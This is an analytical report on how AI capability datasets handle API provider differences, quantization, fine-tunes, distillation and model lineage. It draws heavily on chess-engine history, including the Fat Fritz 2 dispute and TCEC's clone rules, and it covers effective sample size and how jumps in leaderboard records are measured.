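When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can sell access to the model under the same name. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) presents a statistical test for whether they all serve the same model. An auditor collects answers from a provider and from a trusted copy of the weights, then tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), this method could identify public services that deviated from the published weights.

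The 2025 paper proposes a test that needs only one answer per question from the provider. The auditor generates many answers with the trusted copy, scores every answer, and checks where the provider's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so too many high or low ranks over many questions reveal a difference.

Such tests work less well on a provider that is trying to cheat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that use the right model only for questions they recognise from benchmarks, or that randomly mix in answers from a cheaper model. If a fifth of the answers come from the cheaper model, the average difference shrinks to a fifth, and an auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it.

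Honest providers can also produce very different scores. Willison republished an Artificial Analysis chart from August 2025 that compared hosted copies of one open model. Six of the eleven hosts scored 93.3%, Amazon scored 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0%, and CompactifAI scored lowest at 36.7%. CompactifAI's developer sells heavily compressed versions of open models and advertises that they keep the original accuracy. If the tested copy was one of these, it would be better to list it as a separate model than as a port.

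A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing regular audits of providers. The firm runs the official weights on its own machines, following the developer's instructions, and expresses each provider's result as a percentage of the result from that run. It tests tool use, hard academic questions and reasoning over long documents, and counts the three equally. Each result has a 95% confidence interval.

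The first audit covered three models. Most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it. Some providers of GLM-5.2 limited answer length so tightly that the model was cut off while still reasoning, and the most restrictive scored half the reference or less on the academic questions. Some providers of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, scored 22% on the tool-use test, compared with 37% for the reference, because providers differ in how they handle the model's requests to use tools.

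In all these cases the provider, not the model, caused the lost points. A dataset that keeps the best result among providers therefore comes closer to measuring what the weights can do, though the best of several scores is also partly due to luck.

#### Fewer digits per weight

Storing weights in fewer bits can save a lot of memory. The 816 billion weights of Meta's Muse Spark Open take up about 1.6 terabytes at sixteen bits each and about 0.4 terabytes at four bits. But the weights have to be rounded, since a four-bit number can have at most 16 different values. To reduce the rounding error, the format used for most of Kimi K3's weights divides them into groups of 32 and gives each group its own scaling factor.

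A provider's copy of a model departs from the original if it rounds the numbers further than the developer did. Four-bit numbers can be the original format. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists several reference copies that use four or eight bits because the developer released the model that way.

Artificial Analysis names extra rounding as one possible cause of lower scores but doesn't measure its effect separately. The largest losses in the first audit had more ordinary causes, such as limits on answer length, so a gap between two providers can't be assumed to come entirely from rounding.

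### Chess programs on new machines

Faster hardware alone usually doesn't change a language model's answers, but it can raise a score if the test has a time limit, as the Coding Agent Index does. Chess programs depend on speed much more directly, because they choose moves by searching possible continuations. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes a rating list on which programs had about four seconds per move. At 9.2 million positions a second, a program could examine about 37 million positions in that time, and the same program on a machine twice as fast could examine twice as many.

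Chess testers have dealt with this problem since the 1980s. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) plays programs against each other and rates them from the results. It lists each program with its machine, so the same program on a faster computer can have a second entry. CCRL, the rating list with four seconds per move, tries to keep conditions comparable by using a reference machine. It also offers a shorter list with only the best version of each program, so that one program can't fill the top places.

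CCRL has replaced its reference machine several times as hardware became obsolete, moving from a 90 MHz Pentium to a far faster Intel i7. Fritz 5.32, a program from 1997, was still on the list with its result from the Pentium. The gap between its rating and that of Stockfish 14, the leader on the i7, would therefore reflect both better software and better hardware.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* fits a straight line to the SSDF ratings of the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. It looks for jumps equal to at least ten years of progress and finds none. The largest it mentions, in 2008, was equal to four years.

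In that year the SSDF moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz Athlon computer to a 2.4 GHz machine with eight times as much memory. At the same time, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook its predecessor, Rybka 2.3.1. AI Impacts makes no correction for the new machine, but a footnote quotes an analysis by the researcher Katja Grace that separates the effect of the hardware from that of the program. Two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also showed large jumps at around that time, so the new program was much better. But the SSDF's jump was roughly 120 points larger than theirs, and the average program on its list also gained about that much.

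A 120-point gain raises a program's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 67%. That part of the jump came from the testers' decision to upgrade their computers, which added several years of hardware progress to the SSDF's list at once. The same thing can happen on AI leaderboards when organisers raise a spending limit or adopt a better scaffold for new models without retesting the old ones.

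Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2026) uses the SSDF's figures for its series from 1985 to 2023, so the SSDF's changes of hardware affect that series too.

Later researchers tried to measure how much of the progress in chess came from hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the "hardware overhang" at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation. This means that with modern software, computers could have reached a given strength about a decade earlier than they did.

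Running every program on the same machine does not fully remove the effect of better hardware. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* points out that developers used large computers to produce some of the knowledge built into modern programs, such as complete tables of endgames. A modern program on an old machine therefore still benefits from computation that nobody could have run when the machine was new.

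### Best configuration or fixed configuration?

The argument for using the best configuration is that it shows what people can do with a model. Someone assessing whether GPT-6 Astra could be dangerous would learn more from its 99.9% score than from its 62.7%, because a malicious user would not stick to the weaker scaffold. The ECI's rule of keeping the highest score on each benchmark follows the same reasoning.

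The best configuration anyone has tried may be far from the best possible one, so the record partly reflects how hard people searched, as with the private variants on Arena. The record can also go to whoever spent the most, so the cost should appear next to the score.

A fixed configuration is better for finding out what a new model added. If two models use the same scaffold, instructions and budget, these can't explain the whole difference between their results. ARC Prize gives this reason for keeping its Standard scaffold, even though Astra does much better without it.

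But identical conditions may suit some models better than others. Epoch AI requires answers to GPQA Diamond in a set format and gives no points for a right answer in the wrong format. Three older models scored between 13% and 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. They were bad at following the format, so their scores barely measure their knowledge of science.

Developers can also train a model for the scaffold that a leaderboard uses. *DCAS* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that every fine-tuned model it tested did worse in at least one scaffold other than the one used in training. The fine-tuned models' scores also varied much more between scaffolds than the base models' scores did. A single fixed scaffold would therefore favour whichever developer had trained with it. The study recommends testing each model in several scaffolds, including at least one not used in its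 training.

For most datasets, the sensible choice is to publish a fixed-configuration series and a best-configuration series side by side. ARC Prize now does this for ARC-AGI-3 and names the scaffold used for each result. In the best-configuration series, each system should have the date of its newest part. If someone writes a better scaffold for GPT-6 Astra in 2027 and sets a record with it, the record belongs to 2027, even though the weights are from September 2026.

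## Fine-tunes, copies and the tracing of model descent

In February 2021, the German company ChessBase started selling a chess program called Fat Fritz 2 for €99.90 and advertised it as the "new number 1". Most of it was Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop in public. Albert Silver, who made Fat Fritz 2, had replaced Stockfish's neural network with one he had trained. People who compile datasets of AI models face a similar problem when a company fine-tunes another company's open model and releases the result under a new name. If the new model sets a record, the original developer may deserve most of the credit.

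### Fat Fritz 2 and its choice of opponent

A modern chess program, or engine, has two main parts, a search through possible continuations and a neural network that judges how good the resulting positions are. In *Statement on Fat Fritz 2*, Stockfish's maintainer, VandeVondele, described Fat Fritz 2 as Stockfish with new network weights and a few changed lines of code, such as the engine's name and its list of authors.

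In *Fat Fritz 2*, Silver supported the claim of superiority with a 1,552-game match against Stockfish 12. Fat Fritz 2 won 286 games, lost 99 and drew the rest. This put it 42 points ahead in Elo, the standard chess rating scale. A lead of that size means an expected score of 56%.

Stockfish 12 was five months old by then, and Stockfish had kept improving. Stockfish's announcement of version 13 calls Fat Fritz 2 a copy of "a very recent development version", but ChessBase India's sales page, *Fat Fritz 2.0*, gives Stockfish 12 as the base. If the Stockfish team is right, some of the 42 points come from five months of other people's work.

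Several people then ran their own matches. A user in the TalkChess forum thread *Fat Fritz 2* tested that month's development version of Stockfish against Stockfish 12. The Stockfish team played Fat Fritz 2 against the new Stockfish 13, using the same compiler, settings and openings for both, and a user reposted the results in the forum thread *Fat Fritz 2 is a rip-off* on the free chess site Lichess. Pohl (2021) published an independent test in *SPCC*, and another tester replied with a longer match.

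| Match | Tester | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat Fritz 2 against Stockfish 12 | Silver | 1,552 | Fat Fritz 2 ahead by 42.1 ± 8.5 Elo |
| Development Stockfish against Stockfish 12 | User on TalkChess | 440 | Development version ahead by 63.9 ± 16.9 |
| Fat Fritz 2 against Stockfish 13, fast games | Stockfish team, via Lichess | 65,536 | Stockfish 13 ahead by 18.1 ± 1.3 |
| Fat Fritz 2 against Stockfish 13, slower games | Stockfish team, via Lichess | 65,536 | Stockfish 13 ahead by 10.8 ± 1.0 |
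| Fat Fritz 2 against Stockfish 13 | Pohl | 1,000 | Fat Fritz 2 ahead, 69 wins to 59 |
| Fat Fritz 2 against Stockfish 13 | Tester replying to Pohl | 5,286 | Stockfish 13 ahead by 11.6 ± 3.1 |

Stockfish without Silver's network had therefore improved on Stockfish 12 by at least as much as Fat Fritz 2 had, though the 440-game match is short and its conditions may have differed from Silver's. Fat Fritz 2's win in Pohl's match is no evidence that it was stronger, because it won only 10 more games than its opponent, and two equal engines playing 128 decisive games would typically finish about 11 wins apart.

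The Stockfish team's matches are much more precise, but they don't quite isolate the network's effect. Stockfish 13 was slightly newer than the version inside Fat Fritz 2, so some of Stockfish 13's lead over Fat Fritz 2 may come from later improvements. The cleanest test would run both networks in the same version of Stockfish. Still, Fat Fritz 2 probably inherited its whole lead over Stockfish 12 from the Stockfish code it was built on, and Silver's network may have made the engine slightly weaker.

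A record list that included only official releases would have credited ChessBase with progress that Stockfish's volunteers had already made and published. It would have shown Stockfish 12 as the strongest engine until Fat Fritz 2 beat it by 42 points, and then Stockfish 13 retaking the lead within weeks.

#### The seller's side

Most of what people know about the affair comes from Lichess' *Fat Fritz 2 is a rip-off*, a joint statement by the teams behind Stockfish, Lichess and another free engine, Leela Chess Zero. The teams were angry, and two of them had made the engines that Silver used. But Silver wrote in his own article that his network ran "inside the open source Stockfish binary" and thanked the Stockfish team, so the two sides agree on the basic facts.

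In Lichess' *Full Matthias Wüllenweber Interview*, ChessBase's chief executive admitted to "overzealous boasting" that played down Stockfish, though he pointed out that the packaging named Stockfish in its first claim. ChessBase has since removed the "new number 1" claim from its website.

Wüllenweber also explained how ChessBase had decided the work was original. Under its contract with Silver, the company would publish only if the new network beat Stockfish 12 by a statistically safe margin. "You can't beat something if you clone it," he said. But a copy of a newer Stockfish could pass this test without any contribution from Silver. The test would have been sensible if the rest of the engine had also been Stockfish 12.

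Silver's better argument compared Stockfish to a brilliant brain and himself to its teacher. He argued that the teacher's work still has value even though other people made the brain. His network was twice the size of Stockfish 12's, and he had trained it on different data. In one difficult position, Fat Fritz 2 found the key move in five seconds, while Stockfish 12 took 37. Silver acknowledged that single positions prove little, but a player who wants a second analysis of a game may value an engine that evaluates positions differently, even if it is no stronger. Fat Fritz 2 could therefore belong in a catalogue of analysis tools even if it doesn't qualify for a strength record.

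The court case was about whether ChessBase had followed Stockfish's licence, which lets anyone sell a modified version, however little of it is new, if they publish the modified source code. Two Stockfish developers sued ChessBase for breaking these terms. According to Stockfish's announcement, the two sides later settled, and ChessBase agreed to stop distributing Fat Fritz 2 until November 7, 2023.

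### DeusX, AllieStein and the two-of-three rule

Silver had already caused a similar dispute at the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online tournament. In July 2018 he entered an engine called DeusX. Two days before season 13 began, it became clear that DeusX was a set of network weights running in Leela Chess Zero's engine. In statements reprinted by Chess for All Ages' *Battles of the Chess NNs* (2018), Silver said he had trained the network only on games between humans. Leela had learned by playing against itself.

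The Leela Chess Zero team let DeusX play, partly because they had so little time to react. They then argued in *statement from lczero core dev team 07* (2018) that Silver had put in "incomparably less effort" than he had reused. Chessdom's *Chess bits* reports that Leela won the division and DeusX came second. A Lichess commenter who said they had been TCEC's head administrator at the time wrote that the organisers then began writing rules to exclude such entries.

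By March 2019 there was a written rule, which Kappe, in *Will TCEC need to rewrite their rules?*, quotes. It divided an engine with a neural network into three parts:

1. the code for training the network
2. the network itself, with its weights file
3. the engine that executes the network

At least two of the three had to be unique. DeusX failed because it used Leela's training scripts and engine. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Deus X*, it did not meet the updated criteria in later seasons.

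The rule's most awkward case was AllieStein, which joined in season 15. Allie was a new search program that could run Leela's network, and Stein was a new network that could run in Leela's engine. TCEC had admitted neither separately but accepted the two together.

| Entry | Training code | Network | Playing engine | Unique parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeusX | Leela's | New | Leela's | 1 |
| Allie with Leela's network | Leela's | Leela's | New | 1 |
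| Stein in Leela's engine | Leela's | New | Leela's | 1 |
| AllieStein, as TCEC counted | Leela's | New | New | 2 |
| AllieStein, as a critic counted | Leela's | New | Partly Leela's | 1 |

The last row comes from a reader's reply to *My failed attempt to change TCEC NN clone rules*, a forum post by crem, one of Leela's developers. The disagreement had consequences in season 16, when AllieStein finished half a point ahead of Leela and took its place in the final against Stockfish.

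#### What counts as a part?

Developers disputed all three parts of the definition. crem argued that networks with the same architecture are one network with different training. On this view, someone who trains Leela's architecture on other games has tuned an existing engine, just like someone who adjusts the constants in Stockfish's formulas.

Dietrich Kappe, who trained networks for other engines, replied that people who work on neural networks treat two trained models as different if their training and performance differ. He added that if architecture were the test, everyone would have to give up their place to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose design most of them had followed. crem accepted that, by that test, Leela's own network would be a clone or close to one.

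The playing engine caused the most bitter argument. Adam Treat had written a new search for Allie but used Leela's backend, the code that runs the network efficiently on a graphics card. By crem's estimate, about 90% of the code changes that had made Leela stronger in the past year were in the backend, so Leela's developers were competing against their own improvements. Kappe thought sharing this code was like sharing a mathematics library, since it had nothing to do with chess. Treat pointed out that several engines shared important code for looking up endgames, and nobody called them clones.

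On the training code, crem thought a programmer could write a new script in an hour or two. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, replying in the same thread as Kappe (2019), said he had spent two weeks on the training code for Leela Zero, the Go program from which Leela Chess Zero grew, and a few days on the code for a later engine. He took the rule to mean all the code that does the training, and doubted that even a specialist could write that in an hour. He said the rule would be laughable if it meant only a short file that launches existing software.

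These objections point to a problem with counting parts at all. The rule gives a few days of work on training code the same weight as a year of work on an engine. It also lets people change the result by changing how they define a part. AllieStein has one or two unique parts, depending on whether the backend counts as part of the engine. Clearer definitions could settle where the backend belongs, but they would not make the parts equally important.

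The World Computer Chess Championship requires entrants to submit original work, but they may include other people's code and data if they have the legal right to use them and name the authors and sources. Organisers still have to judge what is original, but the disclosures show them which parts came from other people.

TCEC eventually dropped the rule. Its season 20 rules, which Birchfield posted in October 2020 in *TCEC has no rules regarding engine uniqueness or data training*, have no uniqueness clause and leave invitations to the organisers. TCEC did issue guidelines for NNUE, the type of small, fast network that Stockfish had adopted. Developers could treat the basic NNUE code as a shared library, but all training data had to come from their own engine. *TCEC has removed its NNUE Guidelines* (Birchfield, 2021) reports that TCEC had removed these guidelines by October 22, 2021.

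### How much does a language model inherit?

The two-of-three rule would work even worse for language models, because many developers use the same public software to train and run them. A company that pretrained its own model with these tools would have only one unique part, its weights, and so would a company that spent a weekend fine-tuning someone else's model.

Measuring what the fine-tune added is more useful for a capability chart. A tester can run the fine-tune and its base model on the same questions, with the same instructions, tools, answer-length limit and number of attempts. The base must be the exact version the developer started from, or the tester will repeat Silver's mistake.

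When a fine-tune is compared with its base model, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the result. Suppose that on a 500-question test, only the fine-tune is right on 30 questions and only the base is right on 20. The fine-tune then leads by ten questions, or two percentage points. But with 50 differing results, chance alone typically produces a gap of about seven questions, so a gap of ten is weak evidence of improvement.

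DeepSeek's fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B easily passes such a comparison, since it raised the model's score on OTIS Mock AIME from 5% to 51%. By subtraction, 46 of those 51 points came from DeepSeek's fine-tuning and five from Meta's original model.

The subtraction measures how much better the fine-tune is than what people could already use, which is what matters for a record. It doesn't show that Meta deserves only a tenth of the credit. A network with random weights would have learned very little from DeepSeek's training examples, so without Meta's pretraining the score would have been close to zero. Nearly all of the result required both the pretraining and the examples, so the credit can't be divided cleanly, just as with GPT-6 Astra's scaffold and effort setting.

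The answer can also change from test to test. A fine-tune that gains 46 points in mathematics may gain nothing in general knowledge and still score well there, because its base did. If a dataset includes the fine-tune but has no score for the base, the fine-tune could appear to set a general knowledge record that belongs to the base. The dataset's maintainers can avoid this by accepting a record from a fine-tune only after someone has tested its base.

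### Declared and undeclared ancestors

All this assumes that people know which base model to test. DeepSeek made that easy by including "Llama-70B" in the name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, developers can also name a base model on the model's page. These declarations help in drawing family trees, but they depend on whoever uploads the model. A blank is ambiguous, as it is in Epoch AI's field for base models, and on Hugging Face it may also mean that the developer wanted to hide the model's origin.

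Even complete declarations of descent would not always produce a tree, because one system can take parts from several ancestors. In a reply to kranium's *will Tcec allow Stockfish with a Leela net to play?* (2021), Connor McMonigle, who wrote the engine Seer, traced the parts of several engines that use NNUE-style networks.

| Engine | Training code | Code that runs the network | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
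| Stockfish | Its contributors' own | Adapted from engines for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess | Leela's |
| Ethereal | Its own, which the engine Halogen also uses | Its own | Games against itself |
| Seer | Its own | Its own | Human games and endgame tables |
| Minic | Adapted from Stockfish's and Seer's | Loosely based on Seer's | Games against itself |

Minic therefore descends partly from Stockfish and partly from Seer. A single field for "base engine" could not record this.

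#### Evidence from code and behaviour

When nobody discloses what a system was built from, investigators can look for evidence in its code or behaviour. The lawsuit against ChessBase involved both kinds of evidence, because it also concerned an older engine, Houdini 6. Someone had anonymously posted what looked like Houdini's source code. Lichess' *Stockfish vs ChessBase, Round 1* reports that a Lichess developer compared it with Stockfish's and found well over 1,000 lines that were plainly the same. Some of the code comments mentioned Stockfish by name.

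This showed only that the posted code came from Stockfish. The Stockfish team also submitted evidence to connect that code to the product, showing that a program built from it behaved like the Houdini that ChessBase sold. Wüllenweber thought Houdini's author had expressed the same ideas in his own words. The judge placed the burden on ChessBase to show that Houdini did not come from Stockfish, but the parties settled before any ruling.

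Shared code doesn't show which program came first, or whether either descends from the other, because both may have copied a third. When Treat wrote that several engines used endgame code from Stockfish, other developers replied that the code had not originated there.

#### Comparing weights

For language models, the closest equivalent to comparing code is comparing weights. A simple test takes the same table of weights from both models, treats each table as one long list of numbers, and calculates their cosine similarity. This is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For lists a and b, the formula is

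(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If two unrelated lists contain n random numbers that average zero, their similarity will typically differ from 0 by about 1/√n. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million weights, so the typical difference is only 0.00024.

Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights in random directions, and the total change is a vector a tenth as long as the original weight vector. The similarity between the base and the fine-tune will be 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. With a threshold of 0.0012, five times the typical chance difference, the test would detect this fine-tune and wrongly flag fewer than one unrelated pair in a million.

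Those error rates are too optimistic for real use, because trained weights are not random numbers. Unrelated models may have similar patterns because they have similar architectures and learned from similar text. An investigator should therefore set the threshold by running the test on pairs of models known to be unrelated, and estimate how often the test misses relatives by running it on known fine-tunes.

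A developer can also defeat this test on purpose. The units in a layer of a network have no natural order, so a developer can shuffle them, and shuffle the connections to the next layer in the same way, without changing any of the network's answers. The measured similarity may then fall almost to zero. An investigator can try to match up the units before comparing them, but this is harder if the developer has also removed layers or continued training for a long time. Outsiders also cannot run the test when the suspected copy is available only through a website.

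A high similarity shows that two models are related, but not how. Either may descend from the other, or both may descend from an unreleased third model. Release dates help, though a company can release a fine-tune before its base model.

#### Comparing answers

When the weights are private, an investigator can compare the models' answers instead. The audits of hosting companies in the previous section tested whether two services were running exactly the same model, and a fine-tune should fail that test. To detect descent, the investigator has to test whether two models resemble each other more than unrelated models do.

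Wrong answers are the most informative, because good models give the same right answers whether or not they are related. Suppose two models each get 30% of 1,000 four-choice questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 90 questions. If the three wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, the models will pick the same one on about 30 of those. Agreement on 60 would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

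But some wrong options are much more plausible than others, so unrelated models may choose the same ones. A fairer test compares the suspected copy with a group of unrelated models of similar ability. The investigator measures how often each model makes the same errors as the alleged ancestor, then ranks them. If there are 99 comparison models and the suspected copy is no more closely related to the ancestor than they are, it has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first.

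A test that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs is good for checking one suspicion but poor for searching a whole dataset. The 264 models with published ECI values form 34,716 pairs, so the test would raise about 350 false alarms. If 100 pairs were related and the test caught all of them, fewer than a quarter of the flagged pairs would be related. Investigators who search this widely need a much stricter threshold or a second kind of evidence.

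The rate of missed relatives depends on how much the fine-tuning changed the model's answers, so one figure can't cover all cases. Test conditions matter too. In chess, a similarity test that compares engines' moves found that the engine Fire closely resembled Houdini, but kranium objected to running the test with the engines looking only one move ahead. At that depth, the test mostly measures how the engines judge positions rather than how they search, and the original work may be in the search.

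### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is the hardest case for tracing descent, because the student can learn a great deal from the teacher without containing any of its weights. If the student had its own pretraining, the two models would look unrelated when their weights were compared, but the student's answers could make it look like a fine-tune of the teacher, since it may have learned the teacher's mistakes along with its skills.

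DeepSeek's version of Llama descends from two models. Its weights come from Meta's Llama, but DeepSeek fine-tuned it mostly on answers from its own reasoning model, R1. Comparing weights would trace it to Llama, while comparing mathematical reasoning might well trace it to R1, and both results would be correct.

Chess has a much more prominent example. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (June 2021) welcomed Stockfish's switch to a network trained on Leela's data. The two engines had met in several TCEC finals. Stockfish's developers said they trained the version 14 network on billions of positions evaluated by Leela combined with billions evaluated by Stockfish. They credited the engine's better judgement to this data and to a new network architecture, so the improvement can't all be attributed to Leela.

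Fat Fritz 2 was also a student, if Silver's account is right. He wrote that its training data was about four billion positions from the original Fat Fritz, which ran in Leela's engine, but Wüllenweber described the data as mostly existing games by grandmasters and computers. On Silver's account, Fat Fritz 2's search came from Stockfish and its chess knowledge from an engine in the Leela family, while its weights were new.

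#### Who owns what a student learned?

TCEC's guideline that training data must come from an engine's own play effectively banned distillation, and developers objected to it on several grounds. In *Dangerous turn*, Corbit (2020) argued that taking ideas is simply learning, and that anyone who doesn't want others to use their data shouldn't publish it. Madeleine Birchfield saw a double standard, because TCEC still allowed AllieStein, whose network was trained on Leela's data. She also asked whose data it would be if Stockfish, playing against itself, repeated a game that two grandmasters had played.

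Daniel Shawul, who wrote the engine Scorpio, made the most far-reaching objection. Long before neural networks, programmers had tuned their engines on published games between other engines. If learning from another engine's play makes an engine a copy, many engines that everyone considered original were copies too.

The ban had a reasonable purpose, however. Another developer in the thread wanted each engine to keep its own "personality", and McMonigle argued that a network's strength depends heavily on its teacher, the engine that supplies its training data. He wrote that it was easy to train a strong network on data from Stockfish or Leela. The developers of two weaker engines, RubiChess and Igel, had worked hard to train networks on their own engines' judgements, and neither had come close to a network trained on Stockfish's data. kranium, who had also trained such networks, replied that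 public tools made the process trivial. Both claims can be true, since the tools may be easy to use even if a network's strength comes mostly from its teacher.

Excluding student models from a capability dataset would make little sense. A student that scores 80% has the ability its score indicates, wherever it learned it, and leaving it out would hide what people can use. But the dataset should record teachers separately from base models. The base model shows whose pretraining the developer reused, while knowing the teacher helps explain how a small company could match a leading laboratory so soon, and helps readers judge whether it could have done so if the laboratory hadn't gone first.

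It will often be impossible to identify a model's teachers, the earlier models whose outputs it was trained on. A developer may use answers from several models, rewrite them, or collect web pages that contain AI-written text without knowing which model wrote it. Almost every new model learns something from earlier ones in this way, so a record of teachers is useful only if it is limited to cases where a developer deliberately trained on a particular model's outputs.

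### Why relatives are not independent data

Related entrants can distort a competition directly. Pascutto objected to letting one author enter two engines in a tournament. After the organisers ignored his objections, he entered two of his own, and one of them, Stoofvlees, "nicely gave a full point" to the other, Deep Sjeng. He declined to say whether the game was fair, since his point was that nobody else could tell.

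When related models appear in a dataset, the errors they cause are harder to notice. Suppose a researcher collects 100 open models to find out whether open models do better on one type of test than on another. If the 100 are ten base models and nine fine-tunes of each, they provide far less evidence than 100 separate models would, because a strength or weakness of one base model may show up ten times.

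Statisticians describe this loss with an effective sample size. Suppose N models come in families of m, and any two members of a family have results with correlation ρ, while different families are independent. The average of all N results is then as precise as the average of

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent results. With 100 models in families of ten and a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is 100 / 8.2, or about 12. A researcher who treated all 100 as independent would report a margin of error almost three times too small.

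One remedy is to cap the number of models from each family. The cost of a cap depends on how similar the relatives are.

| Models used from each of ten families | Effective sample size, correlation 0.8 | Effective sample size, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 12.2 | 35.7 |
| Three | 11.5 | 21.4 |
| One | 10.0 | 10.0 |

When models in a family are very similar, a researcher loses almost nothing by keeping three from each family and little by keeping only one, but a strict cap discards most of the evidence when the models differ a lot. The correlation within a family also varies. For Yang and Chen's Qwen fine-tunes, it depended heavily on how the test was scored.

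A cap also needs a rule for which model in each family to keep. Keeping the best scorer would favour large families, for the same reason that private testing on Arena favoured companies with many variants. Keeping the base model is safer for a study of typical performance, but it would be wrong for a list of records because it would delete every record that a fine-tune had set.

The other common remedy is to keep every model but calculate the uncertainty by family. A researcher draws whole families at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until the new sample has as many families as the original. The researcher then recalculates the trend or average, repeats the process thousands of times, and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error. This method doesn't require an estimate of the correlation, but it does require a reasonable number of families, because a few are too small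 a sample to estimate how much families vary.

Both remedies require every model to belong to exactly one family, but a distilled model can belong to two. DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama belongs with Llama by its weights and with R1 by its training examples. If the researcher puts any two linked models in the same family, all of Llama's fine-tunes and all the models distilled from R1 end up together, even though most of them have nothing else in common. In chess, the same rule would put Stockfish, Leela, AllieStein and Fat Fritz 2 into one family, leaving very little to compare.

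The researcher can instead choose the link that matters for the question. A study of training computation should group models by base model, because otherwise it could count the same pretraining twice. A study of whether models make the same mistakes should also account for known teachers, since mistakes can pass from teacher to student. If it isn't clear which links matter, the researcher can calculate the result with both groupings. If a trend is clear when models are grouped by base model but disappears when they are also grouped by teacher, it may rest on one influential teacher, even if the data include many developers.

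## How the choice of unit changes the size of a jump

Leaving out a model's relatives, or merging them into one entry, can make the next record look like a bigger or smaller advance. In Epoch AI's ECI table of September 1, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is 0.77 points ahead of the previous record-holder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Without OpenAI's Pro modes, Fable 5 leads by 3.81 points. Whether either lead is a jump also depends on how fast the record had been rising and how long it had been since the previous record.

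### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden advances in the history of technology and measured them in years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the calculation, which comes down to this formula:

jump = (new score − last record) / past yearly rate − years since the last record

In AI Impacts' example, progress has been running at two units a year, and a record of 600 units has stood for five years when a new development reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. If a record stands for a century and a new technology then beats it by exactly the progress people expected over that century, the jump is zero.

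AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it is at least ten years of progress and "large" if it is at least 100. It requires at least two earlier data points, since a single point gives no trend. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend. If the earlier points were few or scattered, a new point far from the trend line is less surprising.

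The past rate also depends on judgement. AI Impacts takes the average progress between the first and last points of a period, so a researcher has to decide where the period begins. AI Impacts generally keeps the old rate after one surprisingly large advance, but after two in a row it starts a new, faster trend, so a third advance of the same size may not count as a jump.

A researcher can instead measure from a line fitted to all the records. The two methods agree if the last record was on the line. If it was above the line, AI Impacts' method gives a smaller jump.

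The ten-year threshold is too high to be much use for the ECI. Between the first GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score rose by 36 points. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would be about 140 points. Jumps in the ECI are usually equal to weeks or months of progress.

### Claude Fable 5 and the Pro modes

Epoch AI's table has 13 records from OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, to Claude Fable 5. Five are Pro modes (o3-pro and those of GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5). Someone counting models instead of names might leave these out, since o3-pro, for example, runs on the same model as o3.

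Removing the five Pro modes shortens the list by only two, to 11 records, because the ordinary GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 then become records. Merging each Pro mode into its parent model and keeping the higher score also gives 11 records, but Fable 5's lead is very different.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day, 47 days before Anthropic released Fable 5. The jumps below are calculated at a rate of 14 points a year.

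| Treatment of Pro modes | Records | Score to beat | Fable 5's lead | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate entries | 13 | 161.71 | 0.77 points | 27 days behind the trend |
| Left out | 11 | 158.67 | 3.81 points | 52 days ahead |
| Merged into the parent model | 11 | 161.71 | 0.77 points | 27 days behind |

Changing the unit moves Fable 5 from about a month behind the trend to nearly two months ahead of it. The past rate hardly affects this. If we use AI Impacts' method and calculate the rate separately for each list, from o1-mini to the last record before Fable 5, Fable 5 is 29 days behind on one list and 55 days ahead on the other.

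Leaving out the Pro modes also removes OpenAI's most expensive way of running its models while keeping Anthropic's highest setting, since Epoch AI's data for Fable 5 include runs at "max" reasoning effort. Part of the 3.81 points may therefore come from the difference in compute budget. A fair comparison would exclude the highest settings for both companies or for neither.

The choice of unit matters less when we measure from a fitted line, because the line depends less on any single entry. Epoch AI's line through the 13 records stood at 161.95 on the day of Fable 5's release, which puts Fable 5 about two weeks ahead. Fable 5 was behind when measured from the last record because GPT-5.5 Pro had been about six weeks ahead of the line. A line fitted to the 11 records without Pro modes rises more slowly, by 13.2 points a year instead of 14.2, and puts Fable 5 about six weeks ahead. The results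 from the two lists therefore differ by a month, compared with two and a half months when we measure from the last record.

#### How certain is the lead?

The uncertainty in the scores is larger than any of these differences. Epoch AI gives Fable 5 a 90% interval from 159.33 to 165.76, which is over 6 points wide, or about five and a half months of progress. The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is almost the same, from 158.95 to 164.88.

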